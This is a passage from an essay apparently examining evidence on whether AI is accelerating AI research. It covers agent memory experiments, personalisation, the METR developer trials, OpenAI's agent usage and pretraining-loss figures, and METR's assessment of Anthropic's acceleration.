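|---|---|---|
| Folding | A short digest of every attempt, which it can open in full | 8.6% |
| Running summary | One summary of all older attempts, plus the recent ones | 0.3% |
| Deleting lessons | Only lessons it has used in the last five attempts | 4.1% |
| Promoting lessons | Successful lessons become permanent rules | 3.0% |
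| Merging lessons | Similar lessons become one | 2.2% |

The digests and the running summary were the same length, about 12,000 tokens, so the difference came from what they preserved. With the digests, the agent could see an average of 42 earlier attempts, compared with six full ones in the basic version. The running summary had to fit more and more history into the same length, so its account of each experiment became vaguer as the work went on. Patel's coding agent had the same problem when its summary left out the reason for an optimisation.

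Merging lessons sometimes made it less clear when they applied, and permanent rules remained after the solutions they were written for were gone. In one setting, deletion left 31 lessons at the end of a run instead of 312. The strongest of the three models, GPT-6 Sol, used only about one lesson every two attempts and gained less from managing them than the weakest model did. The 32,000-token window is small by current standards, and an agent with a million-token window would have needed digests much later.

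### Searching a complete record

Summaries can lose information, so an agent can instead keep everything and search it. In *PRO-LONG*, Fox, Wang and colleagues (2026) had the harness record each observation, action and result in one file, without deciding in advance what was important. The agent could search this file with any program it wrote. They tested this on games because games take thousands of actions and often depend on much earlier events.

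On the public ARC-AGI-3 games, agents with the record scored an average of 18 percentage points higher than the same agents without one. Some records grew to more than 320,000 lines, of which the agent read only a small part at any time, and it did equally well with a much smaller context window. Scores depended heavily on how the agent could search the record. GPT-5.5 scored 23.1% when it could only open the file, 27.2% when it could also search for text patterns, and 38.3% when it could write programs in Python. With the record available, the agent's own notes added almost nothing, since erasing its workspace after every call lowered its score by half a point.

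Fox and colleagues also tested learning from past failures in NetHack, a dungeon game in which death is permanent. Each agent played five games in the same dungeon. GPT-5.6's best score across the five games averaged 24.5% with the record and 13.5% without it, although the two versions scored similarly in the first game. The agent was usefully learning from experience while its weights stayed fixed.

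This is good evidence for one form of the reasoning-first view. Programming skill made the record useful, and models acquired that skill for other reasons. As they became better programmers, they could make more use of a file that anyone could have kept years ago. For instance, the agent with low scores and a broken data loader could write a program to find every earlier run whose scores had dropped and list what those runs had in common, although it would still have to think of asking that question.

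### When discarding history helps

An agent can also have too much history in view. In *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting*, Tan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave agents four tasks that involved repeatedly improving a program, including one that trains a small language model in five minutes. They compared a single agent, four agents working separately, and a team of four that could see one another's solutions. Three times during the work, the team's harness discarded all its conversations and earlier solutions except the best program. All three arrangements had the same budget of $20 or $40 per task.

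The team that forgot did best on every task. Its largest lead over a single agent was 39%, on a programming-contest problem, and its lead averaged 22% across the four tasks. On the language-model task it was only 2%. These figures include the benefits of having four agents and letting them share solutions, so Tan and colleagues also measured forgetting by itself. They took agents that had stopped making progress on the contest problem and had them make 30 more attempts each, either with their history or without it:

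| Agents | Improvement with history (cost) | Improvement after forgetting (cost) |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 1.6% ($6.66) | 4.5% ($3.44) |
| Four separate agents | 1.9% ($27.51) | 7.0% ($13.97) |
| Team of four | 1.4% ($24.67) | 9.2% ($15.32) |

Forgetting helped in all three cases and cost just over half as much, because the model had less text to process. The sizes of the gains are uncertain because there were only three repeats of each.

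The agents had become more cautious as their sessions grew longer. On the contest problem, a single agent went from changing around a hundred lines at a time to changing a few, and reasoned much less before each change. On another task, which was to make a program run in as few steps as possible, single agents spent two thirds of their money on turns that produced nothing. One declared 1,710 steps the practical limit but later got down to 1,644, and the team that forgot reached 1,077. A fresh agent, with no record of failures in its context, tried larger changes.

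All these experiments used one fairly cheap model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, and stronger models may not get stuck in the same way. The harness erased the agents' conversations and their old solutions together. Agents that started a fresh conversation but kept their old solutions might have done as well or better.

### Whether good records are enough

PRO-LONG's agents did better with a complete history, while Tan and colleagues' agents did better without theirs. Where the history was kept partly explains the difference. PRO-LONG stored it in a file from which the agent could retrieve small pieces, whereas the agents that became timid had their whole past in the context window. The tasks also differed. In a game with hidden rules, the current position doesn't show what the player has learned about those rules. In a programming contest, the best program already contains most of what the agent learned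 from earlier attempts, so it can safely discard the history.

In AI R&D, a good training program contains the ideas that worked but not the many that failed. An agent that forgets the failed ideas will try some of them again, which is expensive when each experiment needs many chips. Research agents therefore need a lasting record of failures, though they may make better decisions if they don't have to read it before each one.

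Nothing in the research-agent studies required a human kind of memory. The agents' weights were fixed, and their work improved with better records, better searching or a fresh start. But none of the studies trained a model on its own experience, so they only compare some kinds of record with others. To find out what human-like memory would add, researchers would have to give two agents the same complete records of a research project, train only one of them on those records, and compare their progress over the following months.

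Records are most likely to fall short in research judgement, which is hard to put into words. But training can supply some of it in advance. In TasteVal, Claude Opus 5.5 chose experiments more efficiently than the experts, although it learned nothing lasting on the job. In a comment on Patel's June essay, a member of the AI 2027 team described a future in which companies train their models further on recent work every week and eventually every day. He gave even odds that AI would learn on the job by the end of 2028, because he expected automated research to help solve the problem sooner.

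Ryan Greenblatt, replying to the same essay on the Dwarkesh Podcast site, thought the gap between people and models was a matter of degree. People notice that something went well or badly and adjust, which is roughly what reinforcement learning does. Models judge their own work less reliably and learn less from each example, but they are improving at both. They can also make up for slow learning by practising far more than a person could and sharing the result with every copy.

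Greenblatt also estimated that a human brain does about 3 × 10²³ calculations in a lifetime, and that companies would soon train models with 10²⁷, or more than 3,000 lifetimes' worth. If a model could learn as much from each calculation as the best people do, a single training run would make it vastly superhuman. He therefore thinks companies will probably automate AI R&D fully while their models still learn less efficiently than people. If he is right, the first automated researchers will have to rely on good records and frequent retraining.

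## Personalisation and knowledge of a particular workplace

An agent with perfect records of a project can still irritate the people it works for or put its code in the wrong place. These are different problems, although people call the remedy for both personalisation. The first is a matter of fitting a person's tastes and history, as when an assistant knows that a user is vegetarian and likes short answers. Tastes mostly affect whether the user likes an answer. The second is a matter of knowing how a particular team, codebase or company works, such as which tests take all night and who has to approve a large training run. This knowledge can determine whether an answer is right.

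Memory alone is not enough for personalisation or for knowledge of a particular workplace. An assistant can remember that a user is vegetarian and still recommend a steak restaurant. Personalisation is also possible without memory. If an engineer puts a description of the user's tastes at the top of every request, the model can fit its answers to that user without keeping anything between sessions. In a workplace, an agent may have every message a team has ever sent and still work as if it were new to the team, while a model trained on a company's code may write in the house style with no record of yesterday's session. *Beyond Similarity* (2026), a paper on memory search for personal agents, separates memory from personalisation, with one group of tests for keeping information over long histories and another for using a person's preferences when they matter.

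### How assistants learn a user's tastes

The simplest method is to store facts. As OpenAI's *Dreaming* explains, ChatGPT's first memory feature, from April 2024, mostly saved things that users told it to remember, such as a trip to Singapore in July. These facts went out of date, so ChatGPT could still respond as if the user were in Singapore after the trip ended.

In April 2025 OpenAI added a background process to ChatGPT that reviews past conversations and records what seems useful. OpenAI calls this dreaming, but the method differs from the dreaming in Google's sleep framework. The June 2026 version also revises its memories as time passes, and users can read and correct a summary of them. In OpenAI's own tests, ChatGPT's accuracy at recalling facts about the user rose from 41.5% with the 2024 system to 82.8% with the new one, according to AI Tool Briefing's *ChatGPT Memory Just Got a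 Major Overhaul*. When the right answer depended on the passage of time, accuracy rose from 9.4% to 75.1%.

A model that has stored a fact about a user must still judge when to use it. Someone who once mentioned a divorce may not want it brought up when they ask about curtains. Companies can teach this judgement through preference training, in which people choose between answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and its scores serve as a reward. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) showed users answers that drew on their stored information in different ways, and trained the second model on which ones they preferred. *UXBench Pro* (2026) found that a user's profile helps most when the conversation has not yet shown what that person wants.

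### How well models can infer preferences

Preferences that a user has never stated are harder to work out. *JARVIS-Bench* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested this using daily logs from 42 people over 28 to 44 days, covering things like food, work, exercise and shopping. Each person also answered 100 multiple-choice questions about their preferences, and 54 models then predicted each answer from four options.

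The best model got 55.0% right from the logs alone, compared with 25% for random guessing. The best score rose to 73.2% when models also received a profile of the person and a deliberately vague summary of that person's survey answers. This extra text removed about two fifths of the errors, but it came partly from the survey the models were trying to predict. Scores would probably be lower on purely real logs, because about half of the roughly 440 events per person were synthetic, and some contained planted clues about preferences. Removing those clues lowered scores by 3 to 6 percentage points, even when models had the profile and summary.

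*CIDER* (2026) tested a narrower skill, predicting what a particular person would be willing to disclose. GPT-5.4 was right 72.45% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 71.98%, while the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B reached 59.70% at best. Stronger models benefited more consistently from seeing more of the person's earlier choices. This gives some support to the reasoning-first view, since better reasoners apparently learn more from the same history.

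### Useful products and faster research

In December 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, predicted that the next big breakthrough would be "infinite, perfect memory", with AI remembering "every detail of your entire life". The Independent's *OpenAI boss Sam Altman predicts next big AI breakthrough* contrasted this with companies' recent focus on reasoning. In the same interview, Altman said that "the main thing consumers want right now is not more IQ", but that businesses still wanted more (Kantrowitz, 2025, *I Spoke With Sam Altman*).

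He was talking mainly about what makes a product useful. A company also has a commercial reason to build such a memory. As Kantrowitz pointed out, users who have told an assistant about years of their lives will find it hard to leave. Neither reason has much to do with the speed of AI research.

A model can be more useful to a particular person despite being less capable in general. Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026), in *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, estimated people's tastes from about 128,000 votes on Arena, a website where users compare answers from two anonymous models. They then simulated a program that picks the best of ten models' answers to each request. The program won 54% of the time against the single best model when it had only the request, and 65% when it also had information about the user's tastes. The models it chose using those tastes averaged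 63 on a benchmark index, compared with 70 for the single best model.

Users still cared about accuracy more than any other quality, but they differed in their liking for things such as tables and length. Describing a user's tastes in the request raised the best model's win rate to 68% on a sample of 100 requests. Links accounted for 42% of the gain over a fresh answer from the same model. A researcher whose assistant adds the right links may save a few minutes a day, but the experiments take as long as before.

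Altman also expected companies to connect their data to OpenAI's systems, which would learn about a company much as they learn about a person. Knowledge of a company could affect research more than knowledge of a person, because a mistake about how the company's code works can ruin an experiment.

### Experienced developers and early AI tools

Much of the evidence on unwritten project knowledge comes from a randomised trial that METR ran in the first half of 2025, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). METR recruited 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for five years on average. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code. The developers listed 246 real tasks, which took about two hours each, and METR randomly assigned each task to either allow or forbid AI. When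 AI was allowed, the developers mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which much stronger models have since replaced.

The developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they could use AI. They had expected AI to reduce their time by 24%, and afterwards believed it had done so by 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted a reduction of nearly 40%.

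Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes and found evidence for five, one of which was that the developers relied on knowledge nobody had written down. One developer said that AI often behaved like a new contributor and didn't choose the right place to make a change. Another described a line of code that had to stay because of an unusual backward-compatibility case. The developers knew what data the program would receive, but this was "very hard to give" the model as context.

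The only evidence for this cause is the developers' own accounts, so the trial can't show how much of the 19% slowdown it explains. There is some quantitative evidence for another cause, familiarity with the project. AI slowed developers more on tasks they knew well and on tasks they could do without looking anything up. This may be because AI lacked their knowledge, but it may also be because AI has less time to save when a person is already fast. The AI tools were also unreliable, and developers accepted fewer than 44% of their suggestions.

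AI sometimes found local knowledge that the developer lacked. One developer asked how the project tested a certain kind of warning, and Cursor found a function for it that the developer hadn't known existed. Even someone who has worked on a project for years hasn't read all of it, but a model can search anything in the files.

### What changed by 2026

METR began a second experiment in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. In February, METR (2026) reported these results alongside the first:

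| Developers | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Ten of the same developers, later | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| New developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both new intervals include zero, and METR thinks the true time savings were probably larger. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made developers more selective about tasks. Those who ran several agents at once found it hard to say how long each task had taken. METR decided to redesign the study, but its *Progress Report* (2026) still concluded that newer models were causing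 "material acceleration".

The ten returning developers presumably knew their projects at least as well as before. If AI's lack of unwritten knowledge were a fixed barrier, it should have kept slowing them down, but it probably didn't. The newer tools may have inferred more of the missing knowledge from the code, or they may have sped up everything else so much that the gaps mattered less. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

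METR (2026) also surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how the question was worded. METR's staff reported smaller gains in value than any other group. They may have been more cautious because they knew that the developers in the first trial had believed AI was helping when it was slowing them down.

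### What users bring to a coding session

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. Claude read the records and classified who had made each decision. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counted as finished, but only 20% of the decisions about how to carry out the work, such as which files to change.

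Claude also rated each user's expertise at the task, which is different from being a programmer. An accountant who has never used Python counts as an expert if they can state exactly which rules a Python program must enforce and notice the case it gets wrong at the end of the month. The sessions rated highest often involved the second kind of personalisation, and Anthropic's example of an expert is someone who knows a codebase and its technical environment deeply.

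Novices succeeded, with evidence such as passed tests, in 15% of their sessions, compared with 28–33% for users rated intermediate or above. When sessions ran into trouble, experts still succeeded in 15% of them and novices in 4%. Novices gave up on 19% of their troubled sessions without producing any code. Each instruction from an expert led to about 12 actions by Claude on average, compared with five for novices. These comparisons adjust for the type of work, its estimated value and other factors.

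The same model judged both expertise and success from the same records, so part of the link could come from how experts write. Someone who gives precise instructions may also be more likely to confirm that the result is right. Anthropic couldn't see whether anyone used the code afterwards. But O'Reilly describes a smaller study at Harvard Business School with a similar result, in which 78 workers used AI on tasks outside their expertise. AI helped all of them equally with ideas, but those whose skills were furthest from the subject did 13% worse than experts at carrying out the work.

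Most of the gain in Anthropic's data came between the novice and intermediate levels, and deep mastery added only a little more. If agents need local knowledge as users do, a working grasp of a project may be enough for most tasks, and it is much easier to write down than everything a veteran knows. But the sessions were mostly ordinary coding and office work, and a research project might depend more on a veteran's deeper knowledge.

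### The new hire and the long-serving colleague

A new hire can solve harder problems than a colleague with ten years on the team and still take longer to make a simple change. In the hypothetical project on mathematics problems, the colleague knows that someone tried a similar idea last year and why they gave it up, which the new hire could spend three weeks finding out.

Written records could have prevented this, but writing them takes time. Suppose the colleague knows 2,000 useful things that nobody has written down, and a typical task depends on three of them. At ten minutes each, writing them all down would take 333 hours, or about two months of work. A new hire who does one task a day and asks three five-minute questions takes up only 15 minutes of the colleague's day, so the team sensibly leaves most of them unwritten.

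With 100 agents each doing one task a day, answering the same questions would take 25 hours a day. The colleague would become the bottleneck, and it would soon be worth recording every answer so that no agent had to ask again. Companies that automate research therefore have a much stronger reason to document their work than companies that hire people. They also get more out of their records, because an agent can search ten years of messages and code reviews that no new hire would have time to read.

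Asking only works if the newcomer knows there is something to ask. An agent may delete a line of code because it looks useless. A note in a handbook won't help unless the agent looks for it, but a comment beside the line might. A test that fails when the line is deleted would catch the mistake even if the agent read nothing. Much of what the colleague knows about code could be recorded in such comments and tests.

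Documentation helps less with knowledge that the colleague can't put into words. This includes research judgement and a sense of which objections the group in charge of the main training run will take seriously. The latter depends on the particular people in the group and changes when those people change.

Agents seem able to contribute to AI R&D despite lacking local knowledge. Kwa estimated researcher uplift from an eightfold rise in merged code in Anthropic's own codebase, though people who knew that codebase directed the work. The lack of local knowledge is more likely to limit how much agents can do without those people. As agents take over more of the experiments, they will increasingly record the reasons for dropping an idea in their own logs, where later agents can find them, and the colleague's ten years of experience will matter less.

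## What has been measured inside AI companies

Company records are the most direct evidence on whether AI speeds up AI research, but they reflect what people and AI achieve together, because people who know the code and the projects still direct the agents. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI published figures on how its researchers use agents and on how well its models predict text, and METR reported on eleven weeks of work inside Anthropic.

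### OpenAI's research intern

In autumn 2025 OpenAI set a goal of having an automated research intern by September 2026. OpenAI defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. On 6 September it announced that, by its own measurements, it had one. Its next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

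An intern of this kind needs little research judgement, because a person chooses the task and defines it clearly. It also doesn't have to improve with experience. OpenAI could therefore meet its goal without solving the problems of research judgement or learning from experience.

By mid-August, agents in OpenAI's research organisation were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, their total running time had been less than the time people worked. The median researcher by agent use used more than $600 of computing a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the top tenth each used more than $7,000 a day. "Researcher" here means anyone in the research organisation, including managers and people who build infrastructure.

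Running time doesn't measure how much useful work agents do. An agent that spends eight hours on a bad idea adds as much to the total as one that spends eight hours finding a serious bug. An agent may also do in one hour what takes a person five. So the figure of 3.1 doesn't measure researcher uplift, which could be higher or lower.

OpenAI also tracked the number of experiments per active experimenter, which rose through 2026 and in August was the highest since tracking began in January 2025. Researchers were using agents more over the same period, but OpenAI's computing power had also grown significantly. More chips would have let each person run more experiments even without agents, so the count can't show how much the agents contributed.

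The work researchers gave to agents also changed between January and August. At first it was mostly code for research and infrastructure. By August agents were doing more of everything, with notable growth in technical help and in monitoring runs. Several teams had been holding office hours for colleagues whose experiments were broken, but attendance fell during 2026 and one team ended its sessions. Fixing a company's internal systems takes knowledge of that workplace, so researchers were evidently getting some of this knowledge from agents instead of from long-serving colleagues.

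OpenAI says that people still set its research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. High-level planning also remained a minimal share of the text that agents produced, but this is weaker evidence that people do the planning. Planning would be a small share even if agents did all of it, because a decision to drop a project can take one sentence while the project's code takes thousands of lines.

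OpenAI had an AI system classify records of agents' work to find out how often they succeeded. Success rates generally rose between January and July for both easier and harder tasks, but a person had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. METR's agents get no such help, and by November they had a 50% chance of completing clearly specified tasks that would take a human up to 27 hours. Part of the difference may be due to models improving in between. Real requests are also vaguer, and a researcher may step in only because they have changed their mind. OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, which probably removed much of the work that depends on judgement.

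### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR looked at how fast Anthropic's models were improving, which is closer to what forecasters want to know than how much the company's agents were doing. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. Anthropic supplied free tokens for the work but didn't pay METR.

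The main published measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number. METR compared how fast this number rose before and after October 2025. The comparison included models that Anthropic had never released, each dated from the day most employees could use it. METR had these models' scores but did not try the models itself.

| Basis of the estimate | Pace since October 2025, compared with before |
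|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's models | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement, using all its evidence | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

The main estimate means that Anthropic's models made about two years' worth of earlier progress in one year. The estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9 because this kind of index depends on an assumption about how much harder the hardest tasks are than the rest. If the gap is smaller than assumed, recent gains are smaller too. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well, and that the METR team was not unanimous about its conclusion.

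METR offered two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier results may be understated, which would exaggerate the later acceleration. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, in which case including those developers makes past progress look faster than it was and the later acceleration look smaller. The published data aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

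The unreleased models matter because a single jump can look like a faster trend. Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at the public models could argue that Anthropic made one big advance with Mythos and then went back to its old pace. The internal models make that much harder to believe. Adding the latest of them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

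AI might have helped by letting researchers try more ideas. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now tried far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest reason for the acceleration. In informal Slack polls, staff said that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster on average at their own work. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, which seems right given how badly the developers in its 2025 trial had judged their own speed.

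METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, although other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. On the main estimate, progress was 1.9 times its old pace. If AI caused 80% of that increase, it would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast by itself. But METR called the 80% substantially uncertain, and Anthropic's own staff did not agree on the figure.

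The speedup came mostly from AI helping people, since AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training. Researchers did describe "signs of life" suggesting that it might soon do so. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR also found no obvious bottlenecks that would stop research from accelerating further over the next year.

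Outsiders cannot check that finding. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said this was to protect confidential information that could help other developers go faster. The redactions covered estimates of algorithmic progress and details of the bottlenecks, evidence that would show which abilities were holding research back. METR said that much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation.

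The estimate matters because Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling of progress, if AI is plausibly the cause, as a warning threshold. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that in the private version of the same document, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered that estimate more likely too high than too low, but still found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

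### Whether the credit belongs to AI or to chips

METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but a company also uses chips for experiments. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that the compute used for experiments accounts for much of the acceleration METR credited to AI.

If AI makes researchers *K* times as productive, they have *K* times as many ideas ready to test. Each experimental chip becomes more valuable, so Anthropic has a strong reason to buy more or take some from other uses. In Greenblatt's model, which weights labour at 0.55 and compute at 0.45, the best response is to increase R&D compute *K*-fold too, provided that extra chips cost the same as earlier ones. The pace then rises by

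$$K^{0.55}\times K^{0.45}=K$$

If *K* is 4, for example, the extra labour alone would make software progress about 2.1 times as fast, and the extra chips alone about 1.9 times. Together they make it four times as fast. On a logarithmic scale, labour contributes 55% of the gain and chips 45%.

Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of the post, gives the resulting split of METR's 80% as 44% for AI and 36% for R&D compute, with the other 20% unexplained. One Anthropic researcher told METR that their work was "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute, no longer bottlenecked on code". METR found no significant shortage of experimental compute over the next year, which is compatible with this because Anthropic can avoid a shortage by adding chips.

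Tadepalli's figures assume that the extra chips don't cost more. If each doubling of R&D compute made the next chip about 2.5 times as expensive, Anthropic would add far fewer, and AI's share could be 80%. Anthropic might also have been slow to move chips from other work. But for that delay to bring AI's share to 80%, Anthropic would have to have made less than a third of the ideal adjustment after a year of acceleration. Tadepalli would be shocked if a leading company paid so little attention to how it used its chips.

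OpenAI's experience in August gives some support to the idea that research chips are valuable and easy to move. After OpenAI tightened security around its Astra model, the chips assigned to Astra-class experiments fell by 59.2% in a week. OpenAI reports that chip use by other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the decline. Its researchers apparently had other experiments waiting, although the figures don't measure how useful those experiments were.

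METR and Tadepalli may disagree more about how to assign credit than about the facts. Anthropic might never have needed the extra chips if AI hadn't produced so many ideas to test, so METR could reasonably have credited the chips' effect to AI. But judging the reasoning-first view requires knowing whether better AI would have been enough without the extra chips. With *K* at 4, better AI alone would have made software progress about 2.1 times as fast, rather than four times.

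Extra R&D compute could also explain why estimates of researcher uplift differ so much. In Greenblatt's model, doubling overall progress takes an uplift of about 5.3 if R&D compute stays on its old trend. The required uplift falls to 3 if the company has twice as much R&D compute as that trend implies, and to 2.5 if it has 2.5 times as much. Kwa's central estimate from Anthropic's code output is also 2.5. METR's result therefore doesn't require the twelvefold speed-up that staff reported. But this calculation leaves out the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, which would raise all three required uplifts.

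### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

Benchmarks depend on which tasks their designers choose, and strong models eventually get nearly full marks. In November OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed comparing companies by how well their pretrained models predict text. If a model gives probability $p_i$ to the piece of text that actually comes next, its average error over *N* pieces is

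$$L=-\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i$$

This is called the pretraining loss or log-perplexity. Perplexity itself is $e^L$. A perplexity of 2 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it had to choose between two equally likely continuations. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the main figures, to which the last column adds the perplexity, assuming natural logarithms:

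| Model or range | Log-perplexity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.7 |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.5 |
| The model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 2.1 |
| Where OpenAI expects further "transformative capabilities" | 0.68–0.70 | 2.0 |

Every model is tested on the same text, which comes from OpenAI's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) used results for 13 models and found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026. After February 2026 it fell by 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast. A fall from 0.76 to the range in the last row would take about three or four years at the old rate and five or six months at the new one.

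A faster fall is surprising because, under the usual scaling laws, each reduction in loss requires several times as much computing power as the one before. If computing power grows steadily, the loss should therefore fall more slowly over time. OpenAI may have found better methods or better data, or increased the computing power it used for training unusually fast. The 13 loss figures aren't enough to tell which of these happened or whether AI helped.

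A sevenfold faster fall in loss also doesn't mean that research sped up sevenfold, because a given reduction in loss doesn't correspond to a fixed gain in usefulness. A small reduction might let a model find a proof that no earlier model could, or it might only help the model predict the variable names OpenAI's engineers choose. If AI agents wrote some of the test code, newer models may predict it better partly because they write in a similar style.

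Pachocki argues that the many techniques added after pretraining mostly use intelligence that the model already gained from predicting text. If he is right, a lower prediction loss should improve many abilities at once, which fits the idea of one underlying ability better than several separate ones. But even a perfect predictor would retain nothing from a session after it ended if its weights were fixed.

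The gains in 2026 were not only gains in reasoning. overfeed.news notes that a chain of thought doesn't lower a model's perplexity. The pretrained model was also improving, before any training in reasoning. OpenAI thinks pretraining could see an avalanche of fundamental advances as soon as 2027, like the one in mathematics. If AI finds those advances, it will have used its reasoning to improve the pretraining that its reasoning depends on, as the reasoning-first view predicts.

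### How forecasters responded

METR's estimate of a doubling was higher than many forecasters had expected. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had predicted that AI would make progress only 1.15 to 1.3 times as fast in 2026. Mowshowitz was surprised that METR's own team had not expected much acceleration.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, called it the most important news about AI risk in the last couple of years. Cotra (2026) concluded in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic had already crossed its warning threshold. Anthropic had said in its stock-market listing documents that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

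Cotra also estimated how much faster the researchers must be working. Doubling overall progress requires algorithms to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast, much as in Greenblatt's model. Cotra used a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the acceleration and AI's share of it. If labour and experimental compute matter equally, and that compute stays on its old trend, researchers must be working 4 to 9 times as fast, which is the square of that range.

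The last step accounts for ideas getting harder to find. A company that moves twice as fast uses up the easy ideas twice as fast. Suppose that doubling the research staff every year used to be just enough to keep progress steady. Sustaining twice that pace would require total research effort to grow about fourfold a year. If the staff still only doubles, the uplift from AI must also double every year to keep the new pace from falling. Cotra therefore estimated that the uplift needed after several months of faster progress would be around 10, but stressed that it could be substantially higher or lower.

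An uplift of 10 is close to what Anthropic's staff reported in the Slack polls, but the agreement isn't strong evidence because the polls are unreliable and Cotra's calculation assumes that R&D compute grew no faster than before. If Tadepalli is right about the extra chips, the doubling could have happened with a much smaller uplift.

For comparison, the AI 2027 scenario forecast that software progress would be 5 times as fast once a superhuman coder exists in March 2027. METR's main estimate is that overall progress is 1.9 times as fast, which on Greenblatt's weights corresponds to software progress about 2.4 times as fast, including any speed-up AI didn't cause. Mowshowitz considers this several months ahead of the scenario. The AI Futures Project gave later dates in December 2025 mainly because it expected smaller speed-ups, and METR's estimate weakens that reason.

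Some forecasters extended the new trend much further. Using Anthropic's data on how much of its research AI does, Benjamin Todd calculated that Claude would lead the company's internal research by mid-2027 and could be close to automating all of it by the end of that year. Earlier in 2026, Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* had looked at revenue, which was growing eightfold a year across the leading companies, compared with 3.2-fold in 2024. But much of the increase in the growth rate came about because Anthropic, which had long been growing tenfold a year, made up a larger share of the total. Such a shift can speed up total growth even if no single company grows faster than before.

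Cotra wrote that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. For that to happen, the pace would have to keep increasing after doubling. If it stays at twice the old rate, the next 12 months will bring another two years' worth of progress at that old rate. METR compared only two periods, so its comparison can't show whether the pace will keep increasing. Anthropic redacted some of METR's material, including its stronger evidence on future bottlenecks.

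When OpenAI published its loss record, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project thanked the company and added, "More than Anthropic did!" (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). The AI Futures Project has proposed caps on both R&D compute and training compute. If Tadepalli is right, a cap on R&D compute would slow progress more than METR's 80% figure would imply.

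### What the records can settle about reasoning

Anthropic's research appears to have sped up while its models were still poor at judging research proposals and retained nothing new after training. When implementing an idea took a day or two, Anthropic's researchers skipped experiments they would otherwise have run. Faster coding made those experiments possible, though people still chose them. The strictest bottleneck view therefore looks wrong for a team of people and AI, since it predicts that improving other abilities does little until the weakest one improves.

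However, people were supplying the abilities that the models lacked. They remembered last year's failures, decided which results mattered and stepped in when agents went wrong. The records therefore don't show what a strong reasoner would achieve without this help. The records fit the period that Kokotajlo and Lifland imagined, in which human scientists direct large teams of agents. How long that period lasts depends on how much direction each agent needs. If every agent needs an hour of a researcher's attention each day, a researcher can direct at most eight in an eight-hour day, however well the agents reason.

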